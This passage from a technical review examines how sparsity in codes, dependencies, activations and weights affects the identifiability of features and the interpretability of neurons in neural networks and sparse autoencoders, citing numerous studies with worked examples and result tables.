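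This can break the tie. Suppose colour changes the output by 2 in one direction and size changes it by 1 in a perpendicular direction. In the rotated code, the two units change the output along (2, −1)/√2 and (2, 1)/√2, which are not perpendicular. But if colour and size had equally large effects, the rotated directions would also be perpendicular, and the tie would remain.

Galperin and Köthe added an explicit penalty of this kind to a normalising flow, a reversible network that turns random noise into data. They trained it on photographs of celebrities with different random seeds and counted the features that reappeared. The penalised flow had up to 150, compared with at most 16 for tuned autoencoders with an information penalty and none for ordinary flows. Reproducible features may not be the true factors, which nobody knows for these photographs. The flow had no bottleneck during training,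 so perpendicular effects can make features reproducible without one.

Narrowing a layer can make its code nonlinear in the factors. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks that classify inputs, where the labels provide information that the impossibility theorem assumes is unavailable. It assumes that the logarithms of the class probabilities are linear in the factors, up to a constant shared by all classes. Let n′ be the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the classes. If the layer has at least n′ units, the part of its activations that the classifier uses is a linear function of the factors in every optimal network. Both the rotated code and the aligned code satisfy this condition. If the layer has fewer than n′ units, the best code is generally nonlinear.

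They tested this with n′ = 8 and layers of 2 to 10 units. With fewer than 8 units, a nonlinear encoder fitted the class probabilities better than a linear one. With 8 or more, both fitted them almost perfectly. When a layer is too narrow for its task, training therefore favours distorting the factors, which does not help separate them.

### How sparsity breaks the tie

Sparsity gives the axes a special role, because rotating a code changes how many of its units are zero. Suppose that colour and size are now features that an input either has (1) or lacks (0), and that training penalises the L1 norm, the sum of the units' absolute values:

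| Active factors | Aligned code | L1 norm | Rotated code | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| Size only | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

Let q be the share of active inputs on which both factors are on. The aligned code's average penalty is (1 − q) × 1 + q × 2 = 1 + q, while the rotated code's penalty is always 1.41. The aligned code therefore has the lower penalty only if q is below 0.41. This means a sparsity penalty favours the true factors when they rarely occur together, but favours mixtures of them when they often do.

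Other rotations do not change this conclusion. For an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees, the average penalty is (1 + q) cos θ + (1 − q) sin θ, which is lowest at one of the two ends. For any q below 1, the penalty rises as θ increases from 0. Training that starts close to the aligned code could therefore stay there even when the rotated code has a lower penalty.

If the factors are independent and each is on with probability p, then q = p/(2 − p), and the aligned code has the lower average penalty as long as p is below about 0.59. But this requires each factor to be absent much of the time, and every ball has a colour and a size. If we coded blue and small as −1 and red and large as 1, all four kinds of ball would have a penalty of 2 in the aligned code and 1.41 in the rotated one, so the rotated code, which mixes colour and size, would always have the lower penalty.

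A penalty on the code isn't enough unless the decoder is also restricted. In the impossibility theorem, f(z) has the same distribution as z, so both have the same average L1 norm and an L1 penalty can't favor z. An SAE avoids this problem because its decoder only adds up directions, which rules out the bending in f.

Sparsity can enter in four places:

- In the code, few units are active on any one input.
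- In the effects on the output, each output depends on few units. This is called dependency sparsity.
- In causal mechanisms, each unit influences few of the variables in a system that changes over time.
- In tasks, each task's predictor uses few units. With enough tasks that rely on different factors, this can also identify the factors up to order and scale.

### Sparsity in the code

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that each data point is y = Aa, where the columns of A are the directions of m features and the code a has at most k non-zero entries, with k less than m. There may be more features than dimensions. They also require the spark condition, which says that no two different codes this sparse may produce the same y. This rules out the ambiguity behind Hu and colleagues' stability score. Given enough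 varied samples, any dictionary of m directions that reproduces the data with equally sparse codes must match A, apart from the order and scale of its columns.

The proof is short when k = 1. For each feature, there is a data point that lies along that feature's direction. A second dictionary must reproduce this point with a single direction of its own, so that direction must be parallel to the original. Two features cannot share a direction in the second dictionary, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition rules out. The two dictionaries therefore match one to one.

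For larger k, (k + 1) random samples from every possible set of k features are enough. With 1,000 features, that is about 1.5 million samples for k = 2, but about 3 × 10²⁴ for k = 10. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem doesn't give the minimum number. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, where the dictionary and codes are unique to within a small error.

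These theorems do not guarantee that an SAE finds the features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that little is known about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions, and that the usual encoder may be too simple to compute the right codes. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with three features at 120 degrees in two dimensions, as in the earlier example of "red", "large" and "round". If the features' true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the optimal SAE they derive outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues prove exact recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every input with any active features has just one.

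Even if features rarely occur together, a wide dictionary can favor entries that combine them. Suppose we add a third direction for "red and large" to the two-unit example. The penalty for an input with both features falls from 2 to 1.41, so the average penalty falls from 1 + q to 1 + 0.41q, which is lower than the aligned code's for any q above 0. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, given enough room, an optimal dictionary can have a separate entry for every data point.

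Dorrell also works out which features can remain in a dictionary of fixed size. Even correlated features can, as long as the others still cover their full range whenever one is off. Independent sparse features meet this condition, but "dog" and "labrador" do not, because "labrador" is never active without "dog". The penalty then favours a separate entry for each breed, or a "dog" entry that is inactive for labradors. The network may still have a general concept of dogs even if its SAE has entries like these.

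Non-negative activations can also make each neuron encode a single factor if the network minimises its total activity. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proves exactly when this happens in a linear autoencoder that penalises squared activations and weights. In the simplest case, colour and size are uncorrelated and run from −1 to 1. A neuron that encodes only colour or only size needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative. A neuron that adds the two needs a bias b equal to minus the lowest sum in the data, and mixing lowers the penalty if b² < 1² + 1².

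If the data include small blue balls, the lowest sum is −2, so b² is 4 and separate neurons are better. If the lowest sum is −1, b² is 1 and the mixture is better. Sparse factors usually favour separation because they are often at their minimum together. Dorrell and colleagues found that, in nonlinear networks, removing such corner cases from the data mixed the neurons much more than adding correlations that kept those cases.

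Zhou and Klindt prove a similar result for classifiers with exactly as many neurons as factors. Under their assumptions about how the data arise, each neuron represents exactly one factor if activations are non-negative and energy is minimal. In their simulations with sparse factors, a network with a ReLU output slowly converged to this code, while the same network without ReLU kept the factors mixed.

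### Sparsity in the effects on the output

Mixing factors also adds dependencies between units and outputs. If colour affects only one output and size only another, the aligned code needs two connections, while the rotated code needs four because each output depends on both units. Counting dependencies can therefore detect even the nonlinear mixtures in the impossibility theorem, which a penalty on the code cannot detect.

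*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that sparsity can identify the factors when the generator is nonlinear, if for each factor there is a set of outputs that have only that factor in common. For example, if one output depends on colour and size, and another on colour and position, they share only colour.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, add two alternatives to this condition. One of them covers a factor that affects one output and none of the others in a set, provided that the set as a whole depends on all the factors. Almost every factor may affect almost every output, as long as the patterns differ enough. The theorem then identifies each factor up to order and a reversible distortion, without requiring the factors to be independent. It assumes that:

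- the generator is smooth and reversible;
- every combination of factor values is possible;
- the effects of the factors vary sufficiently from one input to another;
- the learned model reproduces the data distribution with no more dependencies than the true generator.

If the patterns are not diverse enough, the theory still shows that factors affecting two groups of outputs can be separated from factors affecting only one of them.

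*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) makes the stricter assumption that each factor has "anchor" outputs that depend on it alone. This assumption also makes it possible to determine the number of factors from the data.

Pictures may not satisfy these conditions. In the theory, an output depends on a factor if the factor affects it for even one input. If a ball can appear anywhere, every pixel depends on the ball's colour, size and position in some picture. The three factors then have identical dependency patterns, so none of the conditions can separate them.

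### Sparsity in causal mechanisms

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to physical systems. The factors are fixed parameters, such as the masses of colliding objects, and a causal graph has an arrow from each parameter to every variable it directly influences. If two parameters each influence a different variable, mixing them raises the number of arrows from two to four, as with the connections in the two-unit code.

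A model with no more arrows than the true system provably recovers the parameters, up to order and reversible distortion, if no parameter influences everything that another one does. The model must also reproduce the system's behaviour exactly, and the influence of the parameters must vary enough.

Many systems fail this test if a single graph includes every influence that can ever occur. But an object's mass may matter only during a collision, so Baumgartner and colleagues allow a different graph for each region of states. A parameter then remains unidentified only if another parameter influences all the same variables at all times. Their experiments on four simulated systems support the theory and suggest that these local graphs are often necessary.

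### Latent or dependency sparsity?

Zheng and colleagues compared an L1 penalty on the code (latent sparsity) with one on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the code (dependency sparsity). They added each penalty to three image generators: FactorVAE, a variational autoencoder; EncDiff, a diffusion model; and DisCo, which uses a generative adversarial network. The table shows average DCI disentanglement over three seeds:

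| Model and dataset | No added penalty | Latent sparsity | Dependency sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE, Shapes3D | 0.484 | 0.477 | 0.575 |
| FactorVAE, Cars3D | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.144 |
| FactorVAE, MPI3D | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.384 |
| EncDiff, Shapes3D | 0.901 | 0.891 | 0.947 |
| EncDiff, Cars3D | 0.250 | 0.241 | 0.256 |
| EncDiff, MPI3D | 0.676 | 0.684 | 0.667 |
| DisCo, Shapes3D | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.712 |
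| DisCo, Cars3D | 0.319 | 0.294 | 0.320 |
| DisCo, MPI3D | 0.306 | 0.314 | 0.324 |

Including the FactorVAE score, there were 18 comparisons. Dependency sparsity did better than latent sparsity in 17 of them and better than the original model in 16. Latent sparsity did worse than the original model in 12.

The differences are consistent in direction, but many are smaller than the variation between seeds. One of the largest may reflect a single failed run. On Cars3D, latent sparsity cut the autoencoder's FactorVAE score from 0.708 to a mean of 0.501, with a standard deviation of 0.434. Three runs would give that mean and standard deviation if one scored 0 and the other two about 0.75.

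The evidence from artificial data is clearer. The dependency penalty raised MCC from 0.68 to 0.83 with three factors, from 0.73 to 0.84 with four, and from 0.70 to 0.81 with five.

The image datasets are also poorly suited to latent sparsity. Every car has an orientation and every Shapes3D object has a colour. Because these factors are always present, an L1 penalty on the code should not help to separate them, as the two-unit example illustrates. The comparison is a good reason to prefer dependency sparsity for factors of this kind, but it does not show which penalty is better for a language model, where most features are absent from any given passage.

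## What does a sparsity penalty on activations do to a layer?

Language models have sparse features, which seems to make them well suited to a penalty on activations. The layers that researchers usually penalise are also already sparse without one. *BitSparse* (2026) measured the feed-forward layers, which contain a transformer's neurons, in two models that use the square of ReLU. In the smaller model, with 162 million parameters, about half of the activations were zero at the start of training and 82 percent were zero soon afterwards, although nothing in the loss rewarded zeros. In the other, with 8 billion parameters, the figure was 93 percent. Any benefit from a penalty therefore has to come from the additional zeros it produces.

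### L1 penalties

An L1 penalty adds λ|h| to the loss for every activation h. Its gradient has the same size, λ, however large the activation is, so training pushes an activation of 0.1 down as hard as one of 10. Small activations reach zero, while large ones stay nonzero if they help with the task. With a penalty on h², the gradient shrinks as the activation approaches zero, so few activations become exactly zero.

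The penalty also shrinks the activations it doesn't set to zero. Suppose the task loss is lowest when an activation is a, and a different value h adds (h − a)² to it. If the penalty adds λh for non-negative h, the best value becomes a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, an activation of 3 becomes 2.5 and one of 0.4 becomes 0. Training can also lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by scaling them down and the weights that read them up, as in a sparse autoencoder whose directions have no fixed length.

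Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, used an L1 penalty to make language models more efficient. The penalty is λ times the average absolute activation over all tokens, neurons and layers. Each layer of their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons, and without a penalty an average of 911 were active. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, fewer than 30 were active, a reduction of about 97 percent. Mean accuracy on seven tasks fell only slightly, from 46.4 to 46.2 percent, and even at 3 × 10⁻⁵ the loss stayed within 2 percent of the unpenalised model's. If the loss were 2.5, a 2 percent rise would increase perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by about 5 percent.

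The penalty limits only the average, so the number of active neurons varies widely between tokens. Pieces of web addresses, which usually have a predictable continuation, activated very few neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. Even under the strongest penalty, some tokens activated several hundred. Cetin and colleagues were interested in speed, and their results do not show that the neurons that remain active each have one meaning.

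The effect of an L1 penalty also depends on the activation function. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) reports results from applying L1 during the pre-training of models that use SiLU, a smooth function that is almost never exactly zero. The loss was the same or worse, and the models were less sparse after a later conversion step designed to make them sparse. At the same λ, L1 also raised the loss more without this conversion step than with it.

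### Keeping the k largest activations

A more direct method keeps the k largest activations in a layer for each token and sets the rest to zero. The kept activations are not shrunk, and the researcher chooses the number of active units instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Only the kept units receive a gradient, so each unit learns mostly from the inputs on which its activation is already among the k largest.

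Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They varied k and the number of neurons per layer, and found that the loss was roughly

1.70 × M^(−0.038) × k^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons divided by the model's 256 dimensions. Cutting k from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by about 3 percent, and a layer 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. The price is higher in comparison with an ordinary dense layer. Their main sparse model had 8,192 neurons per layer, 8 of them active, and it only matched the loss of a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer.

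In return, the neurons became much easier to describe. For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge which of 20 new texts would activate it. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 87 percent for the sparse model, 61 percent for the dense model with the same loss and 67 percent for a dense model with the same width. Most of the improvement therefore came from sparsity, since the dense model with the same width was only 6 points better than the one with the same loss.

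This test favours neurons that are rarely active. On average, a neuron in the sparse model is active on about one token in a thousand, so the ten texts that did not activate it were probably about something else. The researchers also chose the other ten texts in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so weak activations counted for less. In a second result, which does not depend on descriptions, they found for 14 of 15 prompts a group of at most 50 neurons that preserved at least 95 percent of the predicted word's original probability when all other neurons were switched off. The median group had 12 neurons.

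*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) also found that extra width can make up for sparsity on Wikipedia text. In a small transformer whose hidden layers were four times as wide as its residual stream, keeping 3 percent of the activations instead of 10 percent raised average perplexity from 61.1 to 63.4. Doubling the width of the hidden layers lowered the sparser version's perplexity to 59.7.

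Top-k harms performance much more when it applies to the hidden state that one layer passes to the next, because all the model's information about a token must then fit into k numbers. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, kept 64 of the hidden state's 1,024 or 2,048 entries in all but the last two layers. They phased the restriction in over the first fifth of training, which helped the models converge. In models with 24 layers, perplexity still rose from 11.8 to 15.0 at the smaller width and from 9.3 to 11.6 at the larger. A model of the smaller width without top-k reached 14.7 with only eight layers.

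Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 56 to 31 percent at the smaller width and from 64 to 33 percent at the larger. Guessing would give about 25 percent. These results contradict Takahashi and colleagues' description of accuracy on other tasks as largely on par. Units in the first few layers did become more selective, each responding to a narrower range of words. The entropy of a unit's activation over the vocabulary was 6 to 7 in these layers, compared with more than 9 in the ordinary model.

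### Dead units

A unit that never makes the top k receives no gradient, so training cannot improve it. An L1 penalty can have the same effect on a ReLU unit by pushing its input below zero for every example. Researchers call such units dead. Korznikov and colleagues gave nearly silent units new random weights every 1,000 steps, but 23 percent of the units in their widest model with k = 8 were still dead at the end. In the main model, which was half as wide, 3.5 percent were dead.

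Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, report higher rates of dead units. They attached an SAE with 8,192 units to an image autoencoder and cut the number of active units from 500 to 50 during training. By the end, 34 percent of the units were dead on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, and 63 percent on Shapes3D. When they used a growing L1 penalty instead, 42 percent were dead on dSprites and 91 percent on Shapes3D.

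Roy and colleagues call this a collapse of interpretability and find it paradoxical that MIG stayed roughly stable. But MIG measures the autoencoder's own ten-unit code, whereas the dead units are in the SAE, so there is little reason to expect the two to change together. Dead units also do not necessarily mean lost features. Shapes3D has six factors, which hardly require 8,192 units, and the reconstruction error remained stable. On Shapes3D, the number of units with a lot of information about some factor fell from 905 to 328 with top-k and to 86 with L1. Even 86 units would be about 14 per factor if they were evenly spread. The count also ignores whether a unit carries information about other factors, so it is a poor measure of disentanglement.

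The more practical problem is that if a layer has to be wider to make up for sparsity, and many of the extra units die, much of the added width is wasted.

### Softmax linear units

An older approach changes the activation function so that large activations suppress small ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in a transformer's feed-forward layers with

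SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with by far the largest shares for the largest numbers. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Raising the input to one unit lowers the shares of all the others, so the gradient makes units compete.

SoLU also shrinks features that are spread over several neurons rather than aligned with one. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

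SoLU alone hurt performance as much as making the model 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation directly after SoLU, which rescales each vector of activations to a standard size. This restored almost all of the lost performance. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, which in most cases meant a difference in loss of no more than about 0.01.

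To measure interpretability, the researchers looked at the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent in the ordinary models to about 60 percent in the SoLU models. With 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 percent, a difference of about five neurons in samples of 60. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU was about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU probably caused only part of the gain.

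Normalisation probably restored performance by bringing back features that SoLU had suppressed. If a feature is spread over many neurons and no single neuron is strongly active, SoLU makes the whole vector small, and normalisation enlarges it again. One of the researchers checked this by taking a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" and judging whether each of about 1,000 examples fitted that description. After normalisation, far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the explanation. SoLU gave some features a neuron of their own and apparently left others in small activations, where they are harder to find than in an ordinary model.

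Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. The same problem affects the 2026 audits of language-model neurons. Tigges and colleagues ran a test in which they removed weak activations. SoLU models would need the same test applied after normalisation, where small activations could matter much more.

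### Penalties on overlap

A training loss can also penalise overlap between representations directly. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, did so in a transformer with one layer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For each word i in a review, they compute

P_i = Σ_{j≠i} (ĥ_i · h_j)²,

where h_i is the word's vector and ĥ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1. P_i is high if the word's direction overlaps with the vectors of other words. The first penalty grows with √P_i for words that a small auxiliary network has marked as important, and its gradient turns their vectors away from those of other words. The second does the opposite for pairs of words that are linked by strong attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between words. It rewards overlap between them, so that the model can still represent how they interact.

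Accuracy rose from 70.2 to 73.0 percent on SST-2, a set of short reviews, and fell from 80.1 to 78.5 percent on the longer IMDB reviews. Nearly all of both changes came from the auxiliary network, which gave 72.6 and 78.4 percent without the penalties. Raising both penalties from 0.1 to 100 reduced accuracy on SST-2 to 63.0 percent.

To test interpretability, Chang and colleagues deleted the 30 percent of words whose vectors overlapped least with the rest. This lowered accuracy on IMDB by 28 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for an ordinary transformer, so the overlap between vectors now reflects which words matter. The test is not evidence about individual neurons, because rotation leaves the products ĥ_i · h_j unchanged and the aligned and rotated codes would therefore receive the same penalty.

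One could penalise correlations between neurons instead of overlap between words. *Training for Interpretability*, an essay on a personal blog, compares this with other methods in a transformer with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. It measures polysemanticity by how evenly a neuron's activation is spread over different kinds of context. These are the approximate results for one setting of each method:

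| Method | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | – |
| L1 penalty | 22.8 | −5% |
| Top 10 percent of activations | 20.5 | −30% |
| Penalty on correlation between neurons | 21.3 | +15% |
| Penalty on polysemanticity itself | 20.3 | −20% |

The correlation penalty reduced correlations by about 40 percent but made neurons more polysemantic. This can happen because two units can be uncorrelated even when each mixes colour and size, as in the rotated code. The penalty on polysemanticity did better, but training with it optimised essentially the same measure used to judge the result. Top-k did best, although about 35 percent of its neurons never activated on the validation text.

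L1 reduced performance more than any other method in the blog's experiments, but barely reduced it in those by Cetin and colleagues. The activation function may explain the difference. Cetin and colleagues used ReLU, whereas about 85 percent of neurons in the blog's model were active without any penalty, which suggests a smooth function that is rarely exactly zero. The blog also tried only two or three strengths of each penalty in a single small model, so its ranking of the methods is tentative.

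### Merging features with neurons to spare

Sparsity pressure can produce polysemantic neurons even in a layer with more neurons than features. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). They studied a toy autoencoder that has to reproduce n features from m hidden neurons, with one feature present in each input. When feature i is present, the hidden activations are a list of m weights, W_i. The output is ReLU(WWᵀx), and the loss includes an L1 penalty on each W_i.

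Leaving aside interference between features, the size of the weight linking feature i to neuron k changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − ‖W_i‖²)|W_ik| − λ.

The first term strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, and the second weakens all of them equally. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²) therefore grow, while smaller ones shrink. As W_i approaches length 1, this threshold rises until only one neuron is left, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

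Two features can start with their largest weights on the same neuron. With n features and m neurons, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features has a 1/m chance of this. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron ends up representing only the stronger one. If the signs are opposite, each feature produces a negative output for the other, which ReLU sets to zero, so the features don't interfere and they keep sharing the neuron.

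The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/4m. With 256 features, that is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. The group's experiments across these widths agreed with the formula. Extra width reduces the problem only gradually, so a training method may need to prevent early collisions rather than just add neurons.

A shared neuron in this model is positive for one feature and negative for the other, so both poles would count as clean in Cammarata's audit, which counts them separately. In the toy model, two features never occur together, so the network never has to represent both at once. If they did, their activations would partly cancel, and separating them would lower the reconstruction error, which should reduce sharing. We should therefore expect incidental polysemanticity mainly among features that rarely occur together, such as French poetry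 and engine parts.

### Training a network together with SAEs

All these methods act on the network's own activations. In 2025, two researchers instead trained a small transformer so that SAEs would find its activations easier to describe. The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, and it learned to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They placed SAEs before and after every layer, five in all, and trained everything together on the loss

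L_task + (1/5) Σ λ_i (reconstruction error_i / ‖X_i‖ + sparsity penalty_i),

where X_i is the activations that SAE i receives. Dividing by their size is necessary because the transformer could otherwise reduce the reconstruction error simply by shrinking its activations.

The researchers then discarded these SAEs and trained fresh ones on both the finished transformer and an ordinary transformer, at a range of sparsity settings. Fresh SAEs test whether the first transformer's own weights have changed in a way that makes its activations easier to describe. A good score from the original SAEs might only show that they and the transformer had adapted to each other as they developed together. The ordinary transformer also had no such SAEs to compare them with.

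The researchers trained ten pairs of transformers. They replaced a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction and measured how much the transformer's loss increased. With about 50 active SAE entries, the loss increased less for the co-trained transformers at every position, although the advantage was less consistent at the third layer. Co-training also reduced the loss increase when reconstructions replaced the activations at all layers at once.

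The co-trained transformers had a slightly lower loss even before this replacement. The researchers suggest that the penalty reduced overfitting, which was a risk because training repeated the small corpus many times. A model trained on a large corpus overfits less, so the penalty might well hurt its performance. Too strong a penalty also hurt the small model.

A lower reconstruction error does not prove that features are better separated, because the transformer could also lower the error by merging features that often occur together, which would leave fewer directions for the SAE to find. The researchers noticed no sign of this when they worked with the features, but a test with known features would be more convincing.

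### Dictionaries with the wrong size or sparsity

An SAE's sparsity constraint can also cause it to fail. In Dorrell's example of "dog" and "labrador", feature splitting gives each breed a separate entry, while feature absorption leaves the "dog" entry inactive for labradors because the "labrador" entry takes over the direction for "dog". Both let the SAE describe a labrador with one active entry instead of two. A dictionary with too few entries can cause feature hedging, in which an entry for one feature also contains parts of others that tend to accompany it.

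*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that hedging also occurs when the dictionary is large enough but too few entries may be active at once. Suppose an SAE can use one entry per input, and half of all large objects are red. Write each direction as (red, large). If the "large" entry is pure, with direction (0, 1), its squared error is 0 for objects that are only large and 1 for those that are large and red, an average of 0.5. If we tilt the direction to (0.5, 1), the error is 0.2 in both cases. Training to reduce reconstruction error therefore pushes the entry toward the mixed direction.

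Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active entries recovered all the features. With 5, every entry was a mixture of features, but the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and here they would have rejected the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that with too few active entries, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so training that starts from it will move away.

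Too many active entries also led to mixtures, but many of the entries remained correct. Training that began with 20 active entries and gradually reduced them to 11 found the right features, while training that began with 2 and increased them to 11 did not fully recover. It therefore seems safer to start too high if the right number is unknown.

For real language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right number of active entries from the average overlap between the dictionary's directions. In the artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the correct setting. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 entries were active, and classifiers that use only a few SAE entries also performed best near that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active entries, and the TopK SAE that Hu and colleagues tested on the same Gemma model had 50. Overlap is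 more useful for ruling out settings that are clearly too sparse than for finding the exact optimum, because in one Gemma layer it was almost equally low over a wide range.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the mixing to correlations between features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) instead argues that features mix if they often occur together, whether or not they are correlated, and that splitting and hedging can arise even in a narrow SAE. The example of large red objects supports the claim about mixing, since training would favor the mixed entry even if half of all other objects were red. But in one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, although any two of them occurred together in 16 percent of inputs. Their SAEs add a learned constant to every reconstruction, which can account for a feature's average and may explain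 the difference.

An SAE with the right size and sparsity can still learn the wrong dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one layer of their sparse transformer. It had as many entries as the layer had neurons, and the same number were active. The SAE direction closest to a neuron's true output direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to it, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. A transcoder, a similar network that predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71, probably because it had to learn both when each neuron is active and what it adds.

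The result also depends on the random starting weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on the language model Pythia-70M from three different seeds, and fewer than 2 percent of the entries appeared in all three. With a penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights, the share rose to about 35 percent of the remaining entries, and adding an entry's direction during text generation produced the expected change in 13.0 percent of trials, up from 6.3 percent. But the penalty also eliminated about 90 percent of the 16,384 entries. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from having a smaller dictionary. They have not compared the penalised SAE with an unpenalised one that starts with about 1,700 entries, which would settle the question.

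## What does sparsity in the weights do?

Weight sparsity means that most of a network's weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few incoming and outgoing connections. A penalty on activations instead limits how many units are active at once, but each unit can still take input from every unit in the layer before it. Some researchers expect weight sparsity to separate features, while others expect it to mix them. The effect depends largely on whether the network is given more neurons to make up for the lost connections.

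### Two opposite predictions

A tight limit on the number of non-zero weights should favour the aligned code, because mixing factors takes extra connections, as in the two-unit example. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that, in a transformer, a neuron with few connections cannot read a concept spread over many entries of the residual stream. Sparse weights should also give the residual stream a privileged basis, which it normally lacks, because most rotations would make many of the zero weights non-zero. Computing the same thing twice, as a fractured network does, also uses up weights that a sparse network could use elsewhere.

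This reasoning depends on the factors already being separate in the inputs and outputs. Suppose instead that a layer's two inputs are c − s and c + s. A unit that copies one input needs one connection, but a unit that recovers colour needs two, so sparse weights favour the rotated code. This might explain why sparse weights did not lead to disentanglement in the simulations from *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022).

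Roy and colleagues argue from superposition that sparsity increases mixing. If a network already has more features than neurons, they reason, sparsification must force more features into each neuron that remains. Their experiments are a poor test of this, because they limited the active units of an SAE rather than its weights and did not measure whether each surviving unit carried more factors. The experiments did show that many units stayed dead with further training. After 100 more passes through the data, 35 percent of units were still dead on dSprites, and on Shapes3D the share had fallen only from 63 to 60 percent. But the paper's counts of specialised units contradict each other. One table gives 1,188 for dSprites after sparsification, while another gives 1,188 before it and 328 after.

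Both arguments could be right under different conditions. Removing connections from a fixed set of neurons leaves less room for features, while spreading a fixed number of connections over more neurons lets each neuron represent fewer of them.

### Training a transformer with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero still received updates, so it could become non-zero again if an update made it one of the largest. They also left each neuron at least four non-zero weights, to reduce the number of dead neurons. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

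The models also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network, so the effects were not entirely due to weight sparsity. Some activation sparsity made the circuits simpler for a given loss, but too much worsened the trade-off between simplicity and loss.

To measure how well the models separated their computations, the researchers looked for the smallest part of a model that could do a particular job. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The procedure for finding a circuit was as follows:

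1. Treat every neuron, every attention channel, and every point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream as a node. Each non-zero weight between two nodes is an edge.
2. Give each node a switch. Turning it off fixes the node's activation at its average over the training data.
3. Train the switches, but not the model's weights, to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node that stays on.
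4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.
5. Count the circuit's edges and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. Turning off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary for the task.

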